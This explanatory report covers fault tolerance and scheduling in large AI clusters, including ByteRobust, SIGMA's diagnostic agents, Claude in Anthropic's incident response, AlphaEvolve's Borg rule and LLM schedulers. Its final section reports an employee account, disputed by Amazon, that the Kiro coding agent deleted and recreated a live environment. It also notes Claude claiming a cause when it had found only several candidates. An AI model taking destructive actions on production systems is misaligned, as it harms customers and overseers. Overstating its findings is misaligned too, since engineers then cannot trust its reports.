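Failure rates differ a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs. The Llama 3 cluster was sixteen times as large, but its failure rate per GPU was about one-sixth as high. At 100,000 GPUs, the Llama 3 rate would mean a failure every 30 minutes. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta put the figure at 18 minutes.

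Even so, more than 90% of the elapsed time in the Llama 3 run went to useful training, and engineers had to make major interventions only three times in the 54 days. Meta's tools recorded every exchange between GPUs and stopped the job automatically when an exchange stalled.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often leaves less work to repeat after a failure, but each save may hold up training. Suppose a save stops training for $\delta$ minutes, the job saves every $\tau$ minutes, and failures come every $M$ minutes on average. A failure falls halfway between two saves on average and so costs $\tau/2$ minutes of work. The share of time lost is then roughly

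$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

The first term shrinks as the interval grows, and the second term rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the standard formula for the best interval:

$$\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

If a save takes one minute and a failure occurs every 186 minutes, the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2 \times 1 \times 186}$, or about 19 minutes, and the job loses 10.4% of its time. It would lose 17.8% if it saved every hour and 21.3% if it saved every five minutes. These figures exclude restart time.

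When each save blocks training for less time, it makes sense to save more often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system ByteDance uses to train its models. ByteRobust copies the model's state into the memory of other machines while training continues, and it can save after every training step. On 16,384 GPUs, each save blocked training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a conventional save. With a 0.02-second save and Llama 3's failure rate, the formula gives an interval of 21 seconds, which is about one training step in Meta's largest tests.

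When saving checkpoints takes almost no time, restarts account for most of the lost training time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They split the job into replicas of several thousand GPUs, each training on its own share of the data, so that a failure stops one replica while the others continue. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

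An agent could have done little to shorten those ten minutes, because the time goes to restarting the job, not diagnosing the fault. Restarting involves finding replacement machines, reconnecting the GPUs (about 200 seconds at that scale), loading the checkpoint and completing a slow first training step.

### Replacing machines before finding the cause

ByteRobust prioritises isolating a fault quickly over locating it exactly. It checks each machine's operating system every two seconds, its GPUs every ten and its network connections every thirty. Without these checks, many faults would show up only when the training software timed out, after about ten minutes. If a GPU disappears, ByteRobust immediately stops the job and removes the machine. It waits for repeated alerts before acting on a network fault, because links often recover by themselves.

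When a failure can't be traced to a specific machine, ByteRobust tests the GPUs and the connections between them. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, ByteRobust goes back to an earlier version of the training code, since engineers change that code throughout a run and sometimes break it.

If even that fails, ByteRobust replays a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. For example, a job might run on 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 might sometimes compute wrong values. ByteRobust first forms six groups of neighbours, and the group of 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. This method works if only one machine is at fault and the replay reproduces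 the error.

When a job hangs without any message, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from every process, which lists the functions the process is currently running. Healthy machines in a training job mostly do the same thing at the same moment, so most traces match. ByteRobust removes the whole group of closely linked machines that contains the machines whose traces differ, typically eight machines when only one or two are faulty.

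Holding back seven healthy machines with eight GPUs each for a full day wastes 1,344 GPU-hours, which is less than the 1,600 that ten more minutes of searching would waste while 9,600 GPUs wait. The decision is also easy to reverse, because a machine that passes its tests can return to service.

ByteRobust replaces the removed machines from a pool that has already started up and passed its own checks. Four spares were enough for 1,024 machines in 99% of expected cases. Wan and colleagues report how often each of the simpler steps was sufficient in 19 large training jobs:

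| Step | Share of failures it resolved |
|---|---|
| Remove a machine that the live checks identified | 32.52% |
| Restart without changing anything | 22.70% |
| Return to an earlier version of the code | 9.20% |
| Replay the job on groups of machines | 1.23% |

In two further production runs, comparing stack traces resolved 24 hangs and slowdowns. One of those runs lasted three months on 9,600 GPUs, and ByteRobust kept training productive for up to 97% of the elapsed time. An agent could have recovered at most the remaining 3%, which is about 620,000 GPU-hours over three months, so even a small improvement would be worthwhile.

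### Faults without a rule

Fixed programs can be very accurate when a fault leaves a clear trace. Meta's tool for hung jobs builds a graph of which GPUs are waiting for which, then follows it to the ones holding up the others. When Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 faults, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of candidates in the rest. Each analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 GPUs.

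NVIDIA has given similar programs broad authority. According to NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview*, NVSentinel removes faulty machines from service, moves their work elsewhere and starts repairs without human involvement, on clusters of up to about 40,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel* explains that it classifies faults with rule-based patterns. A second product diagnoses a failed training job, isolates the faulty part and restarts the job. NVIDIA's *NMC Autonomous Job Recovery User Guide* calls this product's diagnostic component an "engine".

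Silent data corruption is much harder to detect with rules. A faulty chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The GPUs combine their results at every step, so the wrong result soon affects all of them, and often the first sign is that the loss (the measure of the model's error) is no longer a valid number. In a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, seven machines caused 37 interruptions of this general kind, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, engineers traced the problem to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped in value. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of such faults.

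The same symptom can come from a broken machine or a mistake in the code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in large jobs during one month, Wan and colleagues attributed 21 to the infrastructure and 41 to engineers' code. Hardware tests can't find a programming error. An agent could help because it can read the logs, the code and the list of recent changes together.

Because these cases are rare, agents could save less GPU time on them than their difficulty suggests. ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average to resolve an invalid loss value, and 93 seconds to resolve an error in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. But ByteDance recorded only 148 invalid loss values in three months, compared with 19,968 CUDA errors. If those average times held across the whole platform, the invalid values took about 176 hours in total and the CUDA errors about 516. Agents would probably save more engineering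 time than GPU time.

### Agents that write new rules

New kinds of chip are a better opportunity for agents, because nobody has written rules for handling their failures yet. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of 2,144 such accelerators. In an early phase, the cluster averaged 5.52 disruptions a day, many without a recognised error code.

A group of three agents is designed to find the faulty machine. The first proposes an explanation, such as a memory fault. The second writes a program that compares each machine's measurements with its own past measurements and with those of the other machines in the job. The third judges the evidence and either names a machine or asks for another explanation. A fixed program could make the same comparison for one measurement, but a large job produces hundreds of measurements per accelerator every second, and the agents choose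 which to examine.

In July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators stopped with invalid loss values. The agents first suspected seven machines. After looking at earlier jobs, they settled on one that had a history of abnormal log messages and had shown trouble first. The researchers say that isolating it confirmed the diagnosis, but the strength of that confirmation depends on how long they watched afterwards. If a faulty machine corrupts a result once a day on average, isolating the wrong machine would still leave a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of a day without errors, and a 5% chance of three such days in a row.

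A second group of agents writes detection rules. In April 2025, some accelerators hung with a memory error that could come from a hardware fault or from a harmless mistake in a user's program. One agent proposed a rule as code, another corrected it until it ran, and a third tested it on past incidents that had not been used to write it. Each new version had to be at least as accurate as the one before. Within an hour, the agents had a rule that distinguished the two causes.

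This division of work suits agents. The language model can be slow and make mistakes while drafting the rule, and people or tests can check it before anyone depends on it. During later failures, an ordinary program applies the rule in seconds and gives the same answer every time.

The cluster's average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to under ten minutes in July, and the share of hardware failures resolved without human intervention rose from 43% to 98%. Rule-based automation produced these improvements. Although *SIGMA* calls the platform AI-driven throughout the paper, the agents had not yet gone live and only helped engineers offline, according to an appendix.

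Work from 2026 goes further, though with little published evidence. *Plumbline* (2026) describes an agent that traces a failed run to a line of code. At each stage, it chooses the test needing the fewest resources that could rule out an explanation, such as running one operation on an ordinary processor. It then reruns the failed job with a single change to confirm the cause. If no remaining explanation can be tested with one job, a person decides what to do. In AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale*, an agent follows procedures written by senior engineers. It first classifies the failure, then examines either the machines or the performance of the computation.

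*Production-Scale Tracing and Performance Diagnosis for over 10,000-GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a system called ARGUS, which is separate from the Kubernetes agent of the same name that Senja and colleagues tested. The system uses fixed methods to detect an anomaly and suggest where it started, and engineers confirm the cause. In early trials, agents reduced the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. The paper doesn't report how often the agents were right, and a fast wrong answer could do harm that outweighs the minutes saved.

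### Claude and the outages of Claude

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and Yous (2026) injected failures into an inference service set up according to good practice, then tried diagnostic methods made for ordinary web services on it. They concluded that the methods don't generalise to such systems. One reason may be that familiar signals mean something different in model serving. For example, serving software often reserves nearly all of a GPU's memory when it starts, so full memory isn't a warning sign.

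Anthropic runs one of the largest services of this kind, and its engineers can use the company's own model, Claude, when the service breaks. Alex Palcuie, who works on Claude's reliability, told a London conference in March 2026 that he now turns to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he rates Claude as superhuman at gathering evidence but unreliable at interpreting it.

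His best example is from New Year's Eve, when requests to Claude Opus 4.5 were failing with internal errors and he asked Claude to investigate. Claude had a file he had written about how requests move through the system, and another about the company's data. Within seconds it found an unhandled error in the image-processing code. It then read some of the failing requests and noticed that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had started sending them at roughly the same time. These accounts belonged to a batch of about 4,000 that somebody had created from one template, at nine a minute, and the other 3,800 had not yet been used.

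Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have passed the error to another team as a bug instead of calling the people who deal with abusive accounts. Claude went further because running another query took almost no effort, while a tired person on a holiday shift has good reason to stop at the first explanation.

The failure he describes involves the KV cache. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate values (keys and values) for each token and stores them in this cache to reuse. Suppose a customer using the retailer's assistant has pasted in a 20,000-token contract and now asks a 100-token question. The model normally has to process only the 100 new tokens before it can answer, but if the cache is lost, it has to process all 20,100, about 200 times as many. This extra work can overwhelm a large service that loses much of its cache.

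On Anthropic's graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors begin, and both fall together. Claude attributes the errors to a rise in demand every time and recommends more servers, but the real cause is the lost cache. Palcuie doesn't explain why requests double, but customers' programs often retry after an error, which alone could account for the increase. New servers might help with the load, but they would start with empty caches and wouldn't fix the cause.

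He has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions fixes this case but not the next one in which two metrics rise together. He also worries that new colleagues may accept the capacity explanation because they haven't seen the failure before. A better investigation would test where the two explanations make different predictions. If demand had grown, more distinct customers would be sending requests and the cache's hit rate would be unchanged. If the cache had failed, its hit rate would drop first, with no more customers than usual.

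Palcuie's team gets good results from Claude on narrower tasks. Claude starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives, follows one request across several systems, and lists what changed just before the trouble began. It often reports that it has found the cause when it has found three possible causes. Palcuie is willing to try a rollback based on these findings if rollbacks are easy, because the error rate soon shows whether it worked.

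Claude also drafts post-incident reports. The drafts are readable and about 80% complete, but Claude tends to identify only one cause when several things went wrong together. The team therefore tells Claude to leave a marked gap wherever it is unsure, and the report isn't official until a person has filled the gaps. This also helps with later incidents, because an agent that learns from past reports will repeat any mistakes in them.

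Another team uses Claude as the first responder for its testing and release pipeline. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a late-evening message that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude traced this to a setting switched on that morning. Both accounts are collections of cases from Anthropic employees and give no success rate.

### When the agent's model is part of the outage

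Palcuie's conference biography mentions that he has to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. An agent that depends on a model service is useless when that service is down, which creates a circular dependency if the agent's job is to repair it. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Life comes at you fast* noted that an Anthropic incident of about an hour and a half brought Claude Code's availability over 60 days down to "one nine", meaning less than 99%, or more than 14 hours of downtime in total.

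A company that only buys access to a model has the same problem if its product and its agent use the same provider. Suppose the retailer's provider is available 99% of the time, and ten of the retailer's hundred incidents last year were outages at the provider. The agent would have missed those ten and perhaps one of the other ninety, rather than the one in a hundred that 99% availability might suggest.

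An agent that uses a different model may still depend on the infrastructure that has failed. It may run on the same cluster, sign in through the same identity service or read its procedures from a wiki that is also down. In a partial outage, an agent investigating a GPU shortage may take capacity from the customers it is trying to help, because long investigations use a lot of tokens.

Training is less exposed because the agent can run on an existing model while it manages the cluster that trains the next one. A failed training job then doesn't stop the agent, as long as training and serving don't share the machines or network that failed.

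Every step of the fallback has to work without the failed model. Immediate recovery should stay with ordinary programs like those in ByteRobust and NVSentinel, which can remove a machine and restart a job whether or not a model responds. Undoing an agent's half-finished repair should not depend on the model either. If the model failed between two commands, a simple script could undo the earlier ones in reverse order, using a stack like the one in STRATUS.

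A second model can take over diagnosis if it runs elsewhere, for example at another provider or on a reserved machine outside the cluster. A smaller model is enough to read logs and search for recent changes. The backup model needs its own credentials and working connections to the same tools, with the same limits on what it may change.

Alerts must reach a person directly. If they go to the agent first, people can mistake its silence for a sign that nothing is wrong, so a separate timer should call the on-call engineer if the agent hasn't responded within a few minutes. The engineer then needs dashboards, written procedures and login details that don't depend on the service she is repairing.

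She also needs practice. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose their skill if the agent finds the fault and they only approve the rollback, and that junior engineers will never get to learn on easy incidents. The retailer could test all of this on a quiet afternoon by injecting a fault into a test cluster, cutting off the agent's model halfway through a repair, and timing how long the team takes to restore service.

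## AlphaEvolve and language-model schedulers: getting more work from the same machines

A cluster can waste capacity even when nothing has failed. Schedulers and autoscalers decide where jobs run and how many copies of a service to keep, and on a large fleet slightly better decisions free a lot of hardware. A language model can help either by writing a better rule in advance for ordinary software to apply, or by making the decisions itself while the cluster is running. Google has used the first approach across its data centres. The evidence for the second is thinner, and much of it comes from simulations and small test systems.

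### Free memory that no job can use

Suppose the retailer has two machines, each with 8 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. Two search jobs arrive that need 4 cores and 8 GB each, followed by two reporting jobs that need 4 cores and 24 GB each. A scheduler that fills one machine before using the next puts both search jobs on the first machine. That machine now has 16 GB of free memory but no free cores, so it can't take any more work. Engineers call the leftover memory a stranded resource.

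The first reporting job goes to the second machine and leaves 4 cores and 8 GB free there. The second reporting job has to wait, although the free capacity on the two machines adds up to exactly the 4 cores and 24 GB it needs. If the scheduler had put one search job on each machine, all four jobs would have fitted.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem bin packing, and it is hard even when all the items are known beforehand. A scheduler must place each job as it arrives, without knowing what comes next, so it uses a quick rule to rank the machines.

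### How AlphaEvolve searches for a rule

Google schedules its jobs with Borg, an internal system whose design influenced Kubernetes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used language models to find Borg a better rule. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

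1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model returns an edit, which AlphaEvolve applies to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator scores the new program, which then joins the database.

The database also keeps some lower-scoring programs that work differently, because a search that only edits its current best program can get stuck on small variations of it. In tests on two mathematical problems, the search did worse when the researchers gave the model the same starting program every time. To save computing time, the evaluator can try each program on easy cases first and drop the programs that do badly.

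For Borg, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that replayed past snapshots of jobs and machines. The search started from the rule Borg was already using. Let $c$ be the cores a job needs divided by the cores free on a machine, and let $m$ be the same ratio for memory. The winning rule scores the machine as

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they differ. A machine therefore scores well if the job would take a small share of what is free, and about the same share of cores as of memory.

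In the retailer's example, the first search job goes to the first machine. For the second search job, that machine has $c = 4/4 = 1$ and $m = 8/24 = 1/3$, which gives a score of −4.67. The empty machine has $c = 1/2$ and $m = 1/4$, which gives −3.25, so the job goes there. Both reporting jobs then fit.

The rule isn't best for every workload. If the third job had needed a whole machine, putting both search jobs together would have been better. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so another company would have to test it on its own jobs before using it.

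### How Google checked the rule

A search over many candidates can produce a good score by luck. Suppose a thousand new rules are exactly as good as the old one, but the simulator's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The best of them would appear to beat the old rule by about 0.65 points. Google therefore tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, where a lucky score is unlikely to recur. The rule beat the one in production, and Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. According to Novikov and colleagues, measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results.

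Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that the rule had been in production for more than a year. Nobody outside the company can check the 0.7% figure.

The paper doesn't mention a separate human review of the rule, but it does explain why a mistake would do limited harm. Borg first works out which machines are available and able to run a job, and the new rule only ranks those machines, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but can't put a job on a machine that is too small for it. The rule is also short enough for an engineer to read in a minute, which was one reason Google preferred it to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network would have made the decision. Google also found that the rule performed better.

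A gain of 0.7% justifies a long search only on a large fleet. Suppose a search tests 2,000 programs at 50 machine-hours each, using 100,000 machine-hours in total. The gain saves about 61 machine-hours per machine per year, so a fleet of about 1,600 machines would recover the hours spent on the search in a year. A company with 200 machines would need about eight years, by which time its workloads would have changed. A faster simulator would shorten both periods.

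### Faster kernels and later results

Google also applied AlphaEvolve to kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on an AI chip. A kernel that multiplies large matrices splits them into tiles, which must be small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory but large enough that the chip doesn't spend its time moving data. AlphaEvolve wrote candidate rules for choosing the tile size and measured each one on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google used half of the matrix shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the resulting rule.

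The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel takes up only about 5% of training time, so even a perfect kernel couldn't save much more than that. Still, a 1% saving over the 54 days of Llama 3 training for which Meta published records would have come to about 212,000 GPU-hours.

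People checked these changes more closely when a mistake could do more harm. A bad tile size only makes the kernel slower, because the arithmetic stays the same. AlphaEvolve also rewrote low-level code for attention, the operation a model uses to relate the parts of a text to one another, and a mistake there could give customers wrong answers. Software compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The attention kernel became 32% faster. Chip designers likewise verified a change that removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit. Google's standard design tools independently found the same simplification, so AlphaEvolve's main contribution was finding it earlier.

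A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists further results but no new figure for Borg. AlphaEvolve changed how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, reducing the extra writing to disk by 20%. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, where similar work had previously taken people months. It also suggested compiler changes that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

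Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payment company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the throughput of a training pipeline. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. These customer statements come from a product announcement, so they were probably selected from the successes.

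Meta instead uses agents to find and fix code that wastes computing power. Meta (2026) describes a platform on which agents use written versions of its senior efficiency engineers' methods. A tool called FBDetect catches thousands of regressions a week, which are changes that make existing software slower or more expensive to run. According to daily.dev's *Capacity Efficiency at Meta*, a summary of Meta's account, an agent then investigates a regression in about 30 minutes instead of ten hours and opens a pull request with a fix. Meta credits the work with recovering hundreds of megawatts of power, though it is unclear how much of that its engineers would have recovered without agents.

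### The autoscaler's formula

Deciding how many copies of a service to run is a simpler problem than placing jobs, and Kubernetes solves it with one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{new copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{measured load}}{\text{target load}} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean the result is rounded up. If four copies of a web service (called replicas in Kubernetes) run at 90% of their processor capacity and the target is 60%, the autoscaler increases the number of copies to $4 \times 90/60 = 6$. Spreading the same work over six copies lowers the load on each to 60%.

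This works when processor load follows the amount of work. In model serving it often doesn't, because the processor mainly passes text to and from the GPU. Suppose the retailer runs four copies of its assistant, customers are queuing, and the processors are 15% busy. With a 60% target, the formula gives $4 \times 15/60 = 1$, so the autoscaler would remove three of the four copies despite the queue.

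GPU utilisation is only slightly better. It is usually measured as the share of time the GPU was doing anything at all, so a GPU writing one long answer can look as busy as one serving fifty customers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models*, point out that language models also depend heavily on memory bandwidth and the KV cache. The number of waiting requests, or the share of the cache in use, is therefore a better signal. If each of the four copies has 12 requests waiting and the target is 8, the same formula gives six copies.

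A better metric fixes this problem without a language model. A model would be more useful for information that no metric contains, such as a note from the marketing team that half a million customers will get a discount code at noon.

### Language models as schedulers

*Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of language models that help run services in the cloud and at the edge, meaning on smaller machines close to users, such as a server in a shop. In most of the systems, the model interpreted a request or suggested options, and conventional software checked and carried out the decision.

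A system called LLMSched, for example, gives a language model the state of the cluster, the dependencies between tasks and the required service levels. The model proposes which machine should run each task, and a mathematical solver then adjusts the proposal to fit resource limits. In another system, a small language model suggests placements and a separately trained neural network chooses among them. When designs like these beat an older scheduler, much of the improvement may come from the solver or the neural network. LLMSched's developers tested this by removing parts of the system one at a time, which gives stronger evidence than comparing whole systems.

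The studies measure very different things, so the review doesn't give an overall error rate. Many of the scheduling studies used simulations or small test systems, while the systems in production mostly diagnose faults or handle alerts. The choice of measure can matter a lot. For example, the repair system AIM completed 71.9% of its tasks but fixed the failure in only 25% of cases. Wu and colleagues also found that studies often leave out some of the language model's own computing, which can make savings look larger than they are.

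*Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which the review cites, is the best source of direct measurements of delay and cost. Its experiment tested how well models turn written requests into instructions for a scheduler. A user might ask for the text in a photograph, urgently and in high quality, without the photograph leaving the site. The model fills in four fields: the service (text recognition), the location (on site only), the quality and the urgency. An ordinary scheduler then estimates when each permitted machine would finish and picks the earliest.

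The test set had 8,280 such requests. Li and colleagues compared three language models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash) with three decision models, which choose from fixed options instead of writing text. They also tested simpler baselines, including a fixed set of rules and a trained classifier. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so more fields take longer, while the decision model Jev scores all the fields at once. Jev's median delay was 22.7% to 64.5% shorter than that of the fastest language model. On requests with four fields, Jev also cost 59.7% to 80.9% less per correct decision, but got slightly fewer requests completely right.

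Jev was less suitable for requests with more fields, partly because each extra field is another chance for an error. If a model gets each field right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every field right in 92% of four-field requests and 85% of eight-field requests.

The difference in delay mattered far more under heavy load. Jev kept 91% to 95% of requests correct and on time at loads where the language models fell below 10%. Suppose, for example, that a system can interpret four requests at once. It handles five requests a second if each takes 0.8 seconds, and ten if each takes 0.4 seconds. When seven arrive every second, the faster system keeps up, but the slower one falls further behind until most requests wait too long in the queue to finish on time.

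Saving answers for reuse removed most of the difference, because a repeated request needs no new call to a model. But a saved answer can be wrong. The system checks that every field contains a permitted value, but this check would accept "remote allowed" even if the user had asked for the photograph to stay on site. Once saved, this mistake would send every later photograph with the same request text to the wrong place.

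### Rules and live decisions compared

| | A rule written in advance | A language model that decides during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A few arithmetic operations per machine | Can take hundreds of milliseconds per decision |
| Cost per decision | Almost nothing, once the search is paid for | A model call each time, unless a saved answer fits |
| Ease of checking | Engineers can read the rule and replay past workloads before release | Software can check that an answer is allowed, but not easily that it is what the user meant |
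| Effect of an error | Poor placements across the whole fleet until somebody replaces the rule | One poor decision, unless the model misreads many requests in the same way |

A language model is too slow for the busiest schedulers. At 1,000 placements a second and 0.3 seconds per decision, 300 decisions would be in progress at any moment. The model would make each one without information about the other 299, so it might assign many jobs to the same half-empty machine. The scheduler would have to recheck each choice before acting on it, and many jobs would need a second decision.

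For slower decisions, such as how many GPUs to reserve for next week, even a minute's delay hardly matters, and a person has time to read the model's reasoning. The retailer could have a model read the marketing calendar each morning and propose a minimum number of copies for the day, while the autoscaler handles minute-to-minute adjustments.

The effects of errors are harder to compare. A bad rule does the same damage everywhere, but it is predictable, so an engineer can reproduce the problem and restore the old rule. A language model's mistakes are scattered and may not recur when somebody investigates, so they can go unnoticed for longer. For a scheduler that places thousands of similar jobs, a tested rule is the safer choice.

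The two approaches can also be combined. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models could write and revise scheduling rules as workloads change, with a simulator or solver to evaluate them. This would keep the model out of decisions that have to be fast. Google's work on Borg is the best evidence that this approach can work, at least at a company with a good simulator and many machines.

### When the target leaves something out

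Both approaches depend on a target that somebody has to write, and a search will exploit anything the target omits. Suppose the retailer asks for the lowest GPU bill at which its assistant still answers within four seconds, and tests each candidate on last month's traffic. Eight copies of the assistant run on four machines with two GPUs each, but the busiest hour needs only six copies. No machine failed last month, so when the search removes one machine and cuts the bill by 25%, every simulated customer still gets an answer on time.

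The fourth machine was the spare capacity. Without it, when a machine fails in a busy hour, four copies have to do the work of six. If the fourth machine had been kept, six copies would still be running after the failure, enough to handle the load.

The simulation left out machine failures, so it gave spare machines no value. Suppose a machine costs $5 an hour, so removing a spare saves about $3,650 a month. If there is a 10% chance each month that a machine fails at a busy time, and the spare would prevent an outage that loses $50,000 in orders, keeping the spare is worth an average of $5,000 a month.

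Fresh data protects against a lucky score, but another month without failures would have the same gap. Measurements after release can miss the problem too, because they would show a lower bill and answers that were still fast until the first failure.

The autoscaler's target load also sets how much capacity stays spare. A program that minimises cost would treat the unused 40% at a 60% load as waste. If it raised the target to 90%, the autoscaler would add no servers to the four busy web servers in the earlier example. In the simplest queueing model, with one server and random arrivals, the average response takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as long as the work itself, where $\rho$ is the load. That is 2.5 times at 60% and ten times at 90%. A simulator that adds up the work but ignores the queue would not show this slowdown.

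Spare capacity also determines which repairs are possible. Wu and colleagues report that limited capacity at the edge ruled out some remedies for a repair agent called ARM and could prevent full recovery. ByteDance's recovery system for training jobs depends on a pool of idle machines, and an optimiser given a poorly chosen cost target would remove those machines first.

An evaluator can also be wrong about something it does include. Pebble, one of the customers Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote, used an NVIDIA tool that predicts how fast a model will run with different settings. According to Pebble, the tool applied the same correction factor of 0.8 to every workload, so its recommended settings drifted from the best ones. Pebble used AlphaEvolve to search for a better formula and reports that this reduced the prediction error by 56%.

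Writing a good target can take longer than the search. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They could at least check each solution against the mathematical problem, whereas cluster operators may not learn whether they have enough spare capacity until a machine fails at a bad time.

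One remedy is to add a penalty for the problem the score leaves out. Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its demand forecasts and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, to make sure it had enough stock. The retailer with the assistant could similarly remove a random machine in every simulated week and penalise each late answer. The search would then be more likely to keep the fourth machine.

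The charge still has to be about right, but nobody knows exactly what an outage will cost. A fixed limit is safer for anything the company can't do without. The retailer could set the autoscaler's minimum to eight copies and keep that setting out of the code the search may change. It should also watch measurements outside the target, such as how long large jobs wait for a machine and how long the assistant takes to recover when an engineer deliberately switches off a machine.

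## The AWS Cost Explorer outage of December 2025

A coding agent with an engineer's access to a live system can do much more damage than a mistake in Borg's placement rule, which could at worst have wasted capacity. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in part of mainland China. Engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon and some of its employees, who spoke anonymously, disagree about whether the agent was to blame.

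### Two accounts of the outage

The employees' account comes from a February 2026 Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the result entirely foreseeable.

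Deleting and recreating an environment is often a sensible repair. It can be the quickest way to clear a fault on a test system built from infrastructure as code, because the files describe everything and nobody depends on the system. On a live system, however, customers lose the service until the replacement works, and any data the files don't describe has to come from somewhere else. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, says in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Kiro tore down and replaced resources through CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, but he gives no source for this.

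Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. It blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions (geographic groups of data centres), and that no customers had enquired about it. A spokesperson told Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that there had been a brief interruption. Quinn objects that Cost Explorer was down for AWS's whole mainland China operation, while Amazon says only one of the two regions there was affected. Both could be right if one region provides the service for the other, but neither Quinn nor Amazon says whether it does.

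Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro was in use, but it told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that the agent deleted a production environment.

| | Employees, in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
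| Kiro's part in it | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | Its involvement was a coincidence; no comment on the deletion |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operators | The engineer's permissions were broader than expected |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | User error |

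### The second incident and the reports of March 2026

Employees also told the Financial Times about a second, earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, the company's previous coding assistant. Amazon's response changed over the following day. It first told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its public rebuttal then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

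Amazon therefore accepts that there was a second event but denies that it happened in AWS. The three statements are compatible, though readers of the first would naturally think of an internal AWS system. The senior employee who spoke of at least two production outages worked for AWS, which somewhat supports the newspaper's version. Neither side has named the system involved.

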